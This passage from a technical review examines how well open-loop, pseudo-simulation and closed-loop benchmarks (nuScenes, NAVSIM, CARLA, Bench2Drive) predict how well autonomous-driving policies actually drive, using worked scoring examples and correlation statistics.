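The same problem appeared on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded scenes, mostly from Boston and Singapore, which many researchers used to test policies that plan from camera images. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) trained a small network, AD-MLP, that receives no images. Its only input is 21 numbers: the car's recent positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight.

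AD-MLP's average displacement error (L2) over three seconds was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a strong camera-based policy, and 1.03 m for UniAD, another well-known one. VAD's planned paths collided with other road users slightly less often than AD-MLP's (0.14% against 0.19%), but that difference amounts to two or three samples out of 4,819. The researchers who built AD-MLP call it an "impractical toy" that couldn't drive in the real world.

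AD-MLP had some help. Its input includes the human driver's recent path, which Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, considered a possible leak of the answer. They removed it, and their version still had an average error of 0.35 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD and 0.46 m for UniAD when those policies also received the car's speed and motion. (The command leaks something too. By common practice it is "turn left" or "turn right" if the recorded car moves more than two metres to that side in the next three seconds.)

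Imitation error on nuScenes predicts closed-loop driving poorly, mainly because the recordings are easy. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of the data is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. A rule that continues at the current speed has an average error of 0.83 m, which is lower than UniAD's when UniAD is not given information about the car's motion.

When given blank images, VAD could no longer detect objects, but its average planning error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. Halving the speed it received as input instead raised the error to 3.19 m. VAD was mostly extrapolating the car's motion, as we would expect from the causal confusion experiments.

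Li and colleagues got a different ranking when they counted how often the planned path crossed the edge of the road. This happened with 2.9% of plans from the network without images and 1.6% from UniAD. In another experiment, they trained their own camera-based policy to recognise the road map as well. Its average L2 error rose from 0.55 m to 0.96 m, so a developer who looked only at L2 would have rejected the change, but road-edge crossings fell from 4.3% to 2.6%.

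No policy drives in these nuScenes tests, so they don't measure how well imitation error correlates with closed-loop performance. But they show that a policy can get a very low imitation error on these recordings without the most basic ability a driver needs.

### Harder recordings help

What happens when AD-MLP has to drive? Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveE2E*, rebuilt 15 Beijing junctions in CARLA and filled them with recorded traffic, using log replay. They trained five policies on these scenes and scored them both ways:

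| Policy | Average L2 error | Success rate | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.89 m | 35% | 62.3 |
| MomAD | 0.98 m | 30% | 61.0 |
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 47% | 77.6 |
| TCP | 2.56 m | 10% | 48.5 |
| AD-MLP | 8.36 m | 1% | 29.0 |

Unlike on nuScenes, the network without images had by far the worst L2 error here, and it also drove worst of the five. Extrapolating the car's motion doesn't work at junctions, because cars there have to turn, stop and give way. Yu and colleagues conclude that open-loop tests are still useful if the scenes are hard and varied enough. Their results support this for telling terrible policies from decent ones.

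The results are less helpful for choosing among the decent policies. Over all five policies, the rank correlation between L2 error and Driving Score is −0.7, so lower error tends to go with better driving. Over the best three it is +0.5, because UniAD has the largest error of the three and drives best. Three policies are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows how two very bad policies can produce most of a correlation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between L2 error and Driving Score for seven policies, including VAD, UniAD and TCP, on a different CARLA benchmark, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample that small.

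### One family of models at different sizes

The best evidence in favour of offline scores comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters on data from about 447,000 hours of human driving. They varied model size, the amount of data and training compute, but kept the basic design and loss function the same. As compute grew, offline loss and displacement error both fell along smooth curves.

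They then briefly trained each model further to follow a route and tested it in 30-second simulations with a mix of replayed and reactive traffic. The number of failed scenarios also fell steadily as training compute increased. The researchers conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They think earlier studies found little agreement between the two because those studies compared models that differed in many ways at once, such as architecture, size and training objective.

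This is a much more controlled experiment than the others, and it makes a blanket dismissal of offline scores hard to defend. Theory also gives some reason to expect the result. The Waymo models choose from a finite list of movements and train on logarithmic loss, and these are the conditions under which Foster, Block and Misra's bound doesn't get worse with the length of the drive. (Their other condition, that some candidate policy matches the expert exactly, probably fails for human drivers.)

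However, the closed-loop measure was partly a measure of imitation. A scenario counted as a failure if the policy caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human had. The paper doesn't report collisions separately, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was in safety. The researchers also used closed-loop tests to adjust each model's preference for making progress, so that all the models were about equally assertive. Without this adjustment, two models with the same offline loss might differ more in closed-loop driving.

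Bigger models don't always do better in other systems. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) tested networks that predict how other road users will move and pass these predictions to a separate planner. More accurate predictions didn't always lead to better driving, and in some cases a version with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well or better. Driving performance also depended on whether predictions stayed consistent from one moment to the next and suited the planner. These networks don't choose the car's path themselves, so the findings don't contradict the Waymo result, but they do limit how far we can generalise from it.

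### Predicting the next version

Developers usually need to know whether a new version of one policy drives better than the old one, and they rarely need to rank 82 assorted models. A correlation across models can be nearly useless for comparing two versions of the same policy.

The first problem is that versions usually differ by very little. Suppose that offline error and Driving Score both follow bell curves across a large group of policies, with a correlation of size r. We take two policies from this group whose offline errors differ by d standard deviations. The chance that the one with the lower error drives better is

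Φ( rd / √(2(1 − r²)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With r = 0.69, the value for UWE, this is about 75% if the errors differ by a full standard deviation. If they differ by a tenth of one, it is 53%, barely better than tossing a coin. Two versions of the same policy share many quirks, which may make the comparison more reliable than this, but the correlation across models can't tell us by how much.

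The other problem is that the relationship depends on what the developer changed. The nuPlan experiments include several cases where the researchers changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Give PDM-Open the centre line of its route | 69 → 85 | 51 → 54 |
| Give PDM-Open its past motion instead | 69 → 72 | 51 → 38 |
| Cut the Intelligent Driver Model's acceleration limit from 1 to 0.1 m/s² | 38 → 48 | 77 → 54 |
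| Add learned corrections to PDM-Closed's path beyond two seconds | 42 → 84 | 92 → 92 |
| Apply those corrections to the first two seconds as well | 84 → 87 | 92 → 58 |

The open-loop score rose every time, but the driving improved slightly once, stayed the same once and got much worse three times. In the fourth row the open-loop score doubled without affecting the driving, because nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of the path. The paper therefore suggests measuring imitation over about two seconds instead of eight. That would remove this problem but wouldn't help with compounding error.

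The Waymo results give some reason to trust a lower offline error as a sign of better driving if the new version is the same network with more data and computing power, but there is much less reason to if the developer has changed the inputs, the planning horizon or the loss function. It would be better to check how often a lower offline error went with better driving when past versions of the same policy were changed in the same way. That requires closed-loop tests of those versions. Guan and colleagues recommend supporting any claim about driving quality with at least one test on real recordings and one in reactive simulation.

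Offline error is least useful when the new version has been post-trained, for example with rewards for avoiding collisions. Yang and colleagues point out that such training is meant to improve closed-loop behaviour. If the policy learns to brake earlier than the human did, its imitation error goes up even if the car is safer.

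## Can rule-based scores on recorded drives replace closed-loop tests?

Like displacement error, NAVSIM's score uses recorded drives, but it comes from simulating what would happen if the car followed the planned path.

### How NAVSIM scores a path

The procedure comes from *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark. The policy receives the sensor data from one real moment and plans a path for the next four seconds. A controller then drives a simulated car along that path on a flat map, in steps of 0.1 s, while the other road users move as they did in the recording. Because the policy gets no further input, the test needs no simulated camera images and takes little compute.

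Software then runs five checks. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, give the exact rules:

- No at-fault collision (NC) is 1 if there is none, 0.5 after one collision with a static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 otherwise.
- Drivable-area compliance (DAC) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the road, and 1 otherwise.
- Ego progress (EP) is the distance covered along the route, divided by an estimate of how far the car could safely have gone. The estimate comes from PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that did so well on nuPlan.
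- Time to collision (TTC) is 0 if the car is ever within 0.9 s of hitting something at its current speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
- Comfort (C) is 1 if acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within set limits, and 0 otherwise.

The PDM Score multiplies the first two, which act as gates, by a weighted average of the rest:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

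We can try this on the two left-turn plans with identical displacement errors. Plan A ran wide across the junction, and Plan B braked. Suppose Plan A covers 18 m of the route in four seconds and Plan B covers 12 m, that PDM-Closed could safely have covered 20 m, and that both plans stay on the road and within the comfort limits.

| Situation | NC | EP | TTC | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, outer lane empty | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | (4.5 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.96 |
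| Plan A, lorry in the outer lane | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan B, nobody behind | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | (3 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.83 |
| Plan B, lorry hits it from behind | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.83 |

PDMS detects the danger in Plan A, which displacement error couldn't do. It misses the danger in Plan B because its rules don't put a car at fault when it is hit from behind. This exemption is reasonable because a replayed lorry can't brake, but as the *NAVSIM* paper acknowledges, it means that events behind the car hardly affect the score. PDMS also penalises timid driving only lightly. A car that sits still on a clear road gets no credit for progress but still scores 7/12, or 0.58.

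The benchmark averages PDMS over about 12,000 test frames. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting the averages of the five checks into the formula instead. For the policy UniAD, this shortcut gives 79.3 out of 100 instead of the actual score of 83.4. The shortcut gives a lower score because failures tend to occur in the same frames, and a frame that already scores 0 for a collision can't lose any more for poor progress.

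NAVSIM also avoids the easy recordings that made nuScenes misleading. Its designers removed frames in which keeping the same speed and heading scored above 80, which lowered that rule's score from 79 to about 22. Policies with cameras scored 83 to 84 on the test set, well above the 65.6 scored by a network that receives only the car's own motion and a navigation command.

To test whether PDMS predicts closed-loop performance, its designers compared it with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 151 planners. PDMS correlated better with that score than nuPlan's open-loop score did, both overall and within each of five types of planner. Some of this correlation was inevitable because PDMS reimplements nuPlan's closed-loop score. The correlation was stronger when the closed-loop runs lasted 4 seconds instead of 15.

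### What the extended score adds

PDMS has no check for red lights, so a policy that runs one without hitting anything loses no points for it. Dauner and colleagues tried to include a check, but errors in the traffic-light labels made human drivers appear to run red lights too often.

NAVSIM v2 has a longer formula, the Extended PDM Score (EPDMS), which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, set out:

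EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

The new gates check whether the car drives in the correct direction (DDC) and obeys traffic lights (TLC). LK measures lane keeping, and HC and EC are two comfort checks that replace the old one. If Plan B also straddled two lanes, it would score (3 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2)/16 = 0.75. Running a red light would reduce its score to 0.

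*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that if the human broke a rule in the recording, the policy gets full marks on that rule. This exemption is sensible when the human crossed into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle, or when the label is wrong. But a policy that goes much further into the oncoming lane than the human did is also exempt from the direction check. Cao and colleagues accept that the exemption could hide important failures.

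### Planning again from a slightly wrong position

Both formulas still score only plans made from the human's position. Pseudo-simulation, the other new part of NAVSIM v2, makes the policy plan a second time from nearby positions:

1. The policy plans from a real frame, and the simulated car follows the plan for four seconds. This gives a first score, s₁, and an end point. Other cars now react to the tested one, although pedestrians still replay the log.
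2. The policy then plans from several synthetic camera views around the point that the human reached after four seconds. The views lie up to 2 m to either side, 0.5 m apart, and at 5 m intervals along the road.
3. Each of these second plans gets its own EPDMS. A weighted average of them gives s₂, and the final score is s₁ × s₂.

The researchers render the views in advance with 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that rebuilds a scene from recorded images as a cloud of small coloured blobs. Each view's weight is proportional to exp(−d²/0.2), where d is the view's distance from the end of the policy's first plan.

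Suppose the first plan scores 0.9 and ends between two views, 0.2 m from one and 0.3 m from the other. The policy scores 0.9 from the nearer view but 0 from the other, because it drives off the road. If we ignore the more distant views, the weights are 0.56 and 0.44, so s₂ is about 0.51. Multiplying this by the first plan's score gives a final score of 0.46. The original one-stage test would have given this policy 0.9.

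Cao and colleagues compared the two-stage score from pseudo-simulation with 8-second closed-loop runs in nuPlan for 83 planners. The two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with the closed-loop results and explained about 80% of their variation, against 0.83 and about 70% for a one-stage score. Pseudo-simulation needed 13 plans per scenario, while the closed-loop run needed 80.

These planners received the exact positions of everything around them instead of camera images, so the 0.89 doesn't show whether the synthetic images are good enough. A separate test used LTF, a camera-based policy trained only on real images. LTF scored 62.3 on real frames, 61.0 on synthetic versions of the same frames and 44.2 on views from shifted positions. Most of the drop therefore came from the change in position, which the test is meant to measure.

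The second stage makes a big difference to the scores of strong policies. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a PDMS of up to 94.6 for its planner, DrivoR, on the original NAVSIM test. The human drivers score 94.8, so there is almost no room left for improvement on that test. On the harder scenes of the NAVSIM v2 leaderboard, DrivoR had an EPDMS of only 54.5 in March 2026, and its collision score fell from 99.1 in the first stage to 92.3 in the second.

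### People as graders

Rule-based scores work badly in unusual situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a data set from Waymo, gives the example of a flock of birds on the road. Calculating PDMS requires the position and future motion of every object, and nobody can draw a useful box around a flock of birds. PDMS also gives a score of 0 to a car that leaves the road, though the car might have to do so to avoid an accident. It deducts points for discomfort too, but a car shouldn't lose points for swerving around a falling scooter.

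Waymo's researchers collected 4,021 recordings of rare situations and had people grade possible responses. They found these situations by filtering driving logs with software and then by hand. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, the software kept 6,888 miles, and reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the batch.

The Rater Feedback Score measures how closely a policy's path matches the paths expert raters preferred. At a chosen moment in a recording, the raters grade three five-second paths from 0 to 10. At least one path must get more than 6, so there is always an acceptable path.

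This helps with the crate in the road. If one graded path passes on the left and another on the right, a policy can score well on either side. However, the score still compares paths by shape, so a good response that resembles none of the three graded paths may do badly. As in the original NAVSIM test, the policy also never has to respond to the results of its plan.

### Eight planners on two benchmarks

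Wang and colleagues also tested whether NAVSIM's scores do better than L2 error, for which they had found a weak result. They collected published results for eight planners that had both a PDMS on NAVSIM and a Driving Score on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short closed-loop routes in CARLA.

| Planner | Collision check (NC) | Progress (EP) | PDMS | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
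| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation between PDMS and Driving Score is 0.90, far higher than any found for L2 error across different designs. Among the individual checks, progress has a correlation of 0.83 and the collision check only 0.45. SafeDrive has the best collision score but ranks fifth in closed loop.

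PDMS almost certainly has some predictive value here, but eight planners are too few to tell whether it is modest or excellent. A standard approximation converts a correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.90 and n = 8, z is 1.47 with a standard error of 0.45. The 95% interval for z is 0.60 to 2.35, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.53 and 0.98. A common adjustment for rank correlations lowers the bottom end to about 0.4.

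The same method gives an interval of 0.30 to 0.97 for progress and −0.37 to 0.88 for the collision check. These overlap too much to conclude that progress is the better predictor. Much of the difference between the two comes from one planner, SafeDrive. Without it, the collision check's correlation rises from 0.45 to 0.67.

A more basic problem with the collision check is that the planners barely differ on it. Five of the eight score between 98.1 and 98.5. On 12,000 frames, a difference of 0.2 points is 24 frames, about what chance would produce if the frames were independent. But the frames come from only 136 scenes, according to *SparseDriveV2* (2026), so they aren't independent and the real uncertainty is larger. The score also varied when NAVSIM's designers trained one policy three times from different random starting points, ranging from 97.7 to 98.0.

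The low correlation means that the collision check can no longer separate good planners from one another, not that avoiding collisions is unimportant in closed loop. Wang and colleagues found that the product of progress and drivable-area compliance alone ranks the eight planners as well as the full PDMS does. Even a perfect collision score wouldn't show that a policy was safe, because 12,000 four-second frames add up to at most 13 hours of driving.

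Wang and colleagues think SafeDrive did worse in closed loop because it is too cautious and gets penalties for driving slowly. That seems doubtful, because they say the version of the Driving Score in this comparison leaves out speed penalties. SafeDrive also makes more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both beat it in closed loop. Noise may explain part of SafeDrive's 7-point gap behind Hydra-NeXt, since the same model's Driving Score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

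### After the first four seconds

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much less encouraging result in *BridgeSim*. They tested policies trained on NAVSIM's data in a new simulator that recreates 421 of NAVSIM's hard scenes. They scored each policy open-loop on a single four-second plan, then in closed loop over 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. The two scores agreed fairly well at four seconds, but the correlation fell sharply once the simulation ran longer than the plan.

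This correlation comes from only about five policies. With so few, even a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.99, so the exact shape of the decline is very uncertain. The decline itself is more believable, because NAVSIM's designers also saw it with 151 planners when they compared 4-second and 15-second runs.

The ranking of two policies can reverse in closed-loop tests. DrivoR is well ahead of LTF on both versions of NAVSIM, but over eight seconds in BridgeSim, DrivoR scored 42.8 and LTF scored 50.1.

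Zhao and colleagues divide the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results into two parts. The first is observational shift, where the simulator's images differ from the training images, so the policy misreads the scene. When they changed only the images and kept the car's motion the same, the policies' plans got much worse. They reversed most of this decline by training an extra network to translate the simulator's image features into ones the policy recognised.

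They call the second part objective mismatch and consider it the main problem. Open-loop training and scoring treat a four-second plan as if the car will carry out all of it in a world that doesn't respond. In closed loop, the car follows the plan for perhaps half a second before making a new one. A policy may therefore choose plans that look good over four seconds but leave the car badly placed for the next decision. It may also keep switching between plans that are each reasonable but don't fit together.

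The researchers let several policies propose candidate plans, then chose among them using either the policy's own scoring or the true EPDMS from the simulator. Choosing by true EPDMS gave better driving, and its advantage grew as the runs got longer. They then built a practical version that estimates each candidate's score and replaces the current plan only with a better one. With reactive traffic, it raised the closed-loop scores of three policies by 17 to 22 points.

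These experiments show that the policies could have chosen better plans, but not that objective mismatch explains the whole gain. BridgeSim's closed-loop score is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average EPDMS, so choosing plans by EPDMS is bound to help. The practical version also assumes an accurate map and good estimates of other road users' speeds, which the original policies didn't have.

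### Why the two studies disagree

The length of the test can't be the whole explanation, because PDMS had a correlation of 0.90 with the results on Bench2Drive, whose routes last far longer than four seconds.

A more important difference is probably what each study compares. Researchers typically train a planner separately for each benchmark, on real images for NAVSIM and on CARLA images for Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues therefore compare designs, and they find that a design that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the other after retraining. Zhao and colleagues move the same trained network from one setting to the other, which is much closer to deploying a policy on the road.

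The correlation also depends on the range of planners compared. Wang and colleagues' sample runs from UniAD, which is weak on both benchmarks, to recent planners that are strong on both. The rank correlation is 0.90 across the whole sample but 0.60 among the five planners with the highest PDMS. Like L2 error, PDMS is better for separating good planners from bad ones than for ranking the good ones.

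NAVSIM's designers don't present the benchmark as a replacement for closed-loop tests, and they strongly encourage developers to use a simulator like CARLA as well. A low PDMS is a good reason to reject a policy early, but a high score doesn't show that the policy can drive for more than a few seconds.

A high score is even weaker evidence if the policy was trained on the score itself. Yang and colleagues report that developers now commonly use PDMS and EPDMS directly as rewards. DiffusionDriveV2 is the planner DiffusionDrive with extra training on such open-loop rewards. Zhao and colleagues report that it does better than the original on NAVSIM but scored 29.8 in eight-second closed-loop runs, where the original scored 43.3.

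## What do closed-loop simulator scores measure, and can they be trusted?

Closed-loop tests can reveal failures that tests on recorded drives can't, but the results depend on how the benchmark scores a drive and how closely the simulation resembles real roads.

### CARLA's Driving Score

CARLA is the most widely used simulator for learned policies, and its main measure is the Driving Score (DS). Wang and colleagues give the formula:

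DS = (1/n) Σᵢ RCᵢ × Πⱼ pᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of routes, RCᵢ is the percentage of route i that the car completes, and pᵢⱼ is the penalty factor for the j-th infraction on that route. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes a route but hits a vehicle and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. If the car gets stuck, the simulator ends the route and the car keeps credit for the part it completed.

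Very different kinds of driving can therefore get the same score. Here are three imaginary policies on a test of 220 routes:

| Policy | What happens | Driving Score | Routes without a failure | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finishes every route but hits a vehicle on 110 of them | 80 | 50% | 110 |
| B | Hits nothing but stops for good 60% of the way along 110 routes | 80 | 50% | 0 |
| C | Finishes every route but hits a pedestrian on 88 of them | 80 | 60% | 88 |

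The fourth column is the success rate, the share of routes that the car completes in time and without an infraction. It doesn't distinguish A from B, and it is highest for the policy that hits 88 pedestrians. The formula also has no term for the speed of an impact, so brushing against a van lowers the score as much as hitting it head-on.

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, found the same problem with existing planners. They parked two cars on either side of a road in CARLA and moved them closer together in 12 steps, until the cars closed the road completely. The test car was 1.84 m wide, and the researchers counted any gap under 2.30 m as blocked, so the right response at the four narrowest widths was to stop.

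Each planner met a blocked road 12 times, three times at each width. Three planners stopped every time, and their average Driving Scores were between 37.8 and 40.6. SimLingo hit the parked cars every time and averaged 52.2, so a developer who went by the Driving Score on these runs would choose it over all three planners that stopped. BridgeDrive also hit the cars in all 12 runs but averaged only 36.1.

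Bulat and colleagues propose a measure called decision accuracy, which averages how often the car gets through a passable gap without touching anything and how often it stops at a blocked one. A car that never moves scores 0.5. Across several kinds of obstacle and oncoming traffic, a rule-based expert scored 0.74 and the best learned planner, TFv6, scored 0.60. Even the planners that stopped reliably for parked cars rarely waited for a gap in oncoming traffic.

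A simpler remedy is to report collisions separately, because a change in Driving Score doesn't show how much the collision rate changed. Kim and Kong (2026), in *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals*, tested a new training method on 100 short CARLA routes. The method raised the Driving Score by 28.0% and cut collisions per kilometre by 62.3%.

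### Bench2Drive

Many recent papers report a planner's Driving Score on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes. *ORION* (2025) describes five routes for each of 44 traffic situations, and *BLUE* (2026) counts 23 weather conditions and 12 towns. Each route is about 150 m long and contains one dangerous situation. The benchmark's designers chose short routes because several kinds of failure can happen on a long one, which makes the total score hard to interpret. The benchmark also gives separate success rates for merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs.

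Scores have risen quickly. In March, *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reported a Driving Score of 86.97 and a success rate of 71.97%. By November, *MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had reached a Driving Score of 96.52.

The March planner had an average Driving Score of 87 but failed on 28% of its routes. According to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024), a route counts as a success only if its Driving Score is 100, so the failed routes must have averaged about 54. That is lower than the 60 points for finishing a route after hitting one vehicle.

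The 3.5 points missing from a score of 96.52 could come from 19 collisions with vehicles, from running about 25 red lights, or from eight routes on which the car hardly moved. MOVER also builds on a version of BridgeDrive, the planner that drove into the parked cars in all 12 blocked runs. Bulat and colleagues didn't test MOVER, so it may not share this fault, but a high Bench2Drive score doesn't rule the fault out.

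Bench2Drive's short routes also give a policy less opportunity to crash. If a policy has a 1% chance of crashing in every 150 m, it will complete 99% of these routes without a crash, but only 90% of routes ten times as long. *Driving on Memory* (2026) compares two related planners on Bench2Drive and finds that the gap between their shares of collision-free routes generally widens with distance, so a 150 m test will make such planners look more alike than they are.

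Planners are usually also trained in the towns where they are tested. According to the March paper, Bench2Drive is therefore comparable to driving within a fixed, familiar area and doesn't test how well a policy drives in new places.

*Fail2Drive* (2026) tests whether planners rely on familiar situations by pairing each of 100 ordinary CARLA routes with a version that keeps the place and traffic but changes one thing, such as the kind of obstacle. Bulat and colleagues quote an average fall of 22.8% in success rate for leading planners. Part of a high score can therefore come from familiarity with the test situations, although the success rate may also have fallen because some of the changed routes are harder.

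### Rules and random seeds

Changing the scoring rules can shift a planner's score by several points without any change in how it drives. Wang and colleagues report that Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under CARLA's own rules and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's. CARLA multiplies the score by 0.70 each time the car drives too slowly. Bench2Drive leaves out this penalty and allows more time for each route. A car that finishes a route but drives too slowly twice, with no other mistakes, scores 49 under CARLA's rules and 100 under Bench2Drive's.

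*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that Bench2Drive reports speed separately, as Efficiency. It compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic at 20 points along each route and averages the results. Either approach is reasonable, but scores from the two aren't comparable. For example, SafeDrive scores 66.8 under Bench2Drive's rules, and comparing that with Hydra-NeXt's 65.89 would put the two planners in the wrong order.

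Scores also vary by chance. *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (2022) found that CARLA can't reproduce a run exactly, and Bulat and colleagues found that this was still true in 2026, even with a fixed random seed. Small differences matter because a car that reaches a junction a fraction of a second later may meet different traffic.

For MOVER, the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.65 points, which on 220 routes corresponds to between three and four collisions with vehicles. If that figure is accurate, the difference between single runs of two equally good planners has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so a lead of less than about 2 points could easily be luck. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of this spread, and weaker planners probably vary more because more of their routes could either succeed or fail. MOVER beat a closely matched version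 of itself by 0.60 points on average and scored higher with every seed, but Li and colleagues describe this margin as within seed variation.

### False alarms and false confidence

Even with sensible rules and many repeats, a score only describes driving in the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can mislead. If the simulator is easier than real roads, it hides failures that would happen there and gives false confidence. It can also introduce problems of its own, causing false alarms, so that engineers waste time fixing failures that wouldn't happen on a road.

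A review of 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality found that most proposed ways of reducing it, but only 61 reported more than one kind of evidence (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion or safety outcomes). For example, a study may show that simulated images look more realistic without showing that a policy drives in simulation any more like it would on a road.

The gap has three main sources: how other road users behave, what the cameras see, and how the car responds to its controls.

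### Simulated road users

Bench2Drive's designers wrote its traffic situations by hand, whereas nuPlan's come from recordings. In nuPlan's closed-loop test, the policy typically drives for 8 or 15 seconds and replans ten times a second. The score combines gates with a weighted average, so an at-fault collision can reduce it to zero. NAVSIM's designers modelled the PDM Score on this design.

nuPlan's score penalizes collisions much more heavily than CARLA's Driving Score does. If Policy A caused a collision in half of nuPlan's scenarios, it would usually score no more than 50 out of 100. Policy B would lose only some of its points for progress in the half where it stopped. The two policies tie on the Driving Score, but their nuPlan scores would be far apart.

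But the simulated traffic partly determines whether a collision happens and who is at fault. In the nuPlan comparison described earlier, replacing log replay with reactive agents raised some of the six planners' scores and lowered others, by no more than four points, but it lowered the score of the human's recorded path by 14. The choice of traffic may therefore affect some planners' scores much more than others'.

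Log replay can make a policy look either less safe or safer than it is. Replayed cars can't brake in response to the policy, and the rear-end collisions this causes are false alarms. But suppose the human driver in the log edged into a queue and another driver slowed down to let them in. In the replay, the other car slows down at the same moment even if the policy has given no sign that it will merge, so the merge looks safer than it is.

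Reactive agents avoid both problems but often yield too readily. The Intelligent Driver Model doesn't simulate distracted or aggressive drivers, so a policy that forces its way into traffic may never be penalized. Scores from tests with reactive agents therefore usually overstate how safe a policy is.

Yu and colleagues chose log replay for their Beijing junctions despite knowing about these problems, because making every road user reactive would have been too slow in such busy scenes. They also argue that current reactive models tend to copy typical paths without using what each road user can see, and can behave erratically at crowded junctions.

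Recordings may also miss some traffic. A car's cameras can't see a cyclist behind a bus, so a simulation built from that car's recordings won't contain the cyclist. Yu and colleagues recorded their junctions with high roadside cameras, then removed every road user that the test car's own cameras had missed.

| Policy | Driving Score with all road users | Without the hidden ones |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 77.6 | 78.5 |
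| VAD | 62.3 | 65.9 |
| TCP | 48.5 | 46.7 |
| AD-MLP | 29.0 | 29.6 |

Three of the four policies did better without the hidden road users. The differences are small enough to be partly due to chance, but they are consistent with less traffic making a junction easier.

### Measuring the realism of traffic

Waymo's Sim Agents challenge compares simulated road users with real ones. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) describes its realism measure, which covers nine quantities:

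- speed, acceleration, angular speed and angular acceleration
- distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision
- distance to the road edge and road departures

The simulator generates many possible futures from one recorded starting point, and the evaluator checks how probable the real outcome was among them. Suppose a real car slowed to about 8 m/s, and the simulated car did the same in 25 of 100 futures. The likelihood is 0.25, and its negative logarithm is 1.39. If the simulated car had slowed to that speed in only one of the 100 futures, the negative logarithm would be 4.61. A lower negative logarithm means more realistic traffic.

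Comparing the distributions of speeds and gaps in simulated and recorded traffic is a better test than checking whether the simulation reproduces the recording exactly, since real drivers could have done several things. It also detects simulated cars that are too careful, because their speeds and gaps would have the wrong distribution.

However, the simulator controls the tested car as well as everyone else. *Beyond Simulation* points out that we can't tell whether a poor result is the fault of the driving policy or the traffic around it. A good result also mostly reflects ordinary traffic, so it doesn't show how people would react to a policy that drives in ways no human in the recordings did, such as stopping abruptly on an empty road.

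### Simulators built from recordings

CARLA's images look like video game graphics. To look more like real camera footage, newer simulators reconstruct streets from driving logs, often with the same Gaussian splatting that NAVSIM v2 uses for its shifted views.

AlpaSim is a closed-loop simulator that renders new camera images at every step from wherever the policy has taken the car (*OpenLongTail*, 2026). It uses separate map and ground layers to check for collisions and for driving off the road. HUGSIM, a similar simulator, gets a new plan from the policy every 0.25 seconds and ends the run if the car crashes or strays from the route.

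A simulator with better images still needs a way to score each drive. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes a public challenge on AlpaSim in which the other road users follow their recorded paths. The challenge ranks policies by a Policy Capability Score, which uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability and each question's difficulty together. This makes the ranking fairer if some scenes are much harder than others, but the score isn't a crash rate.

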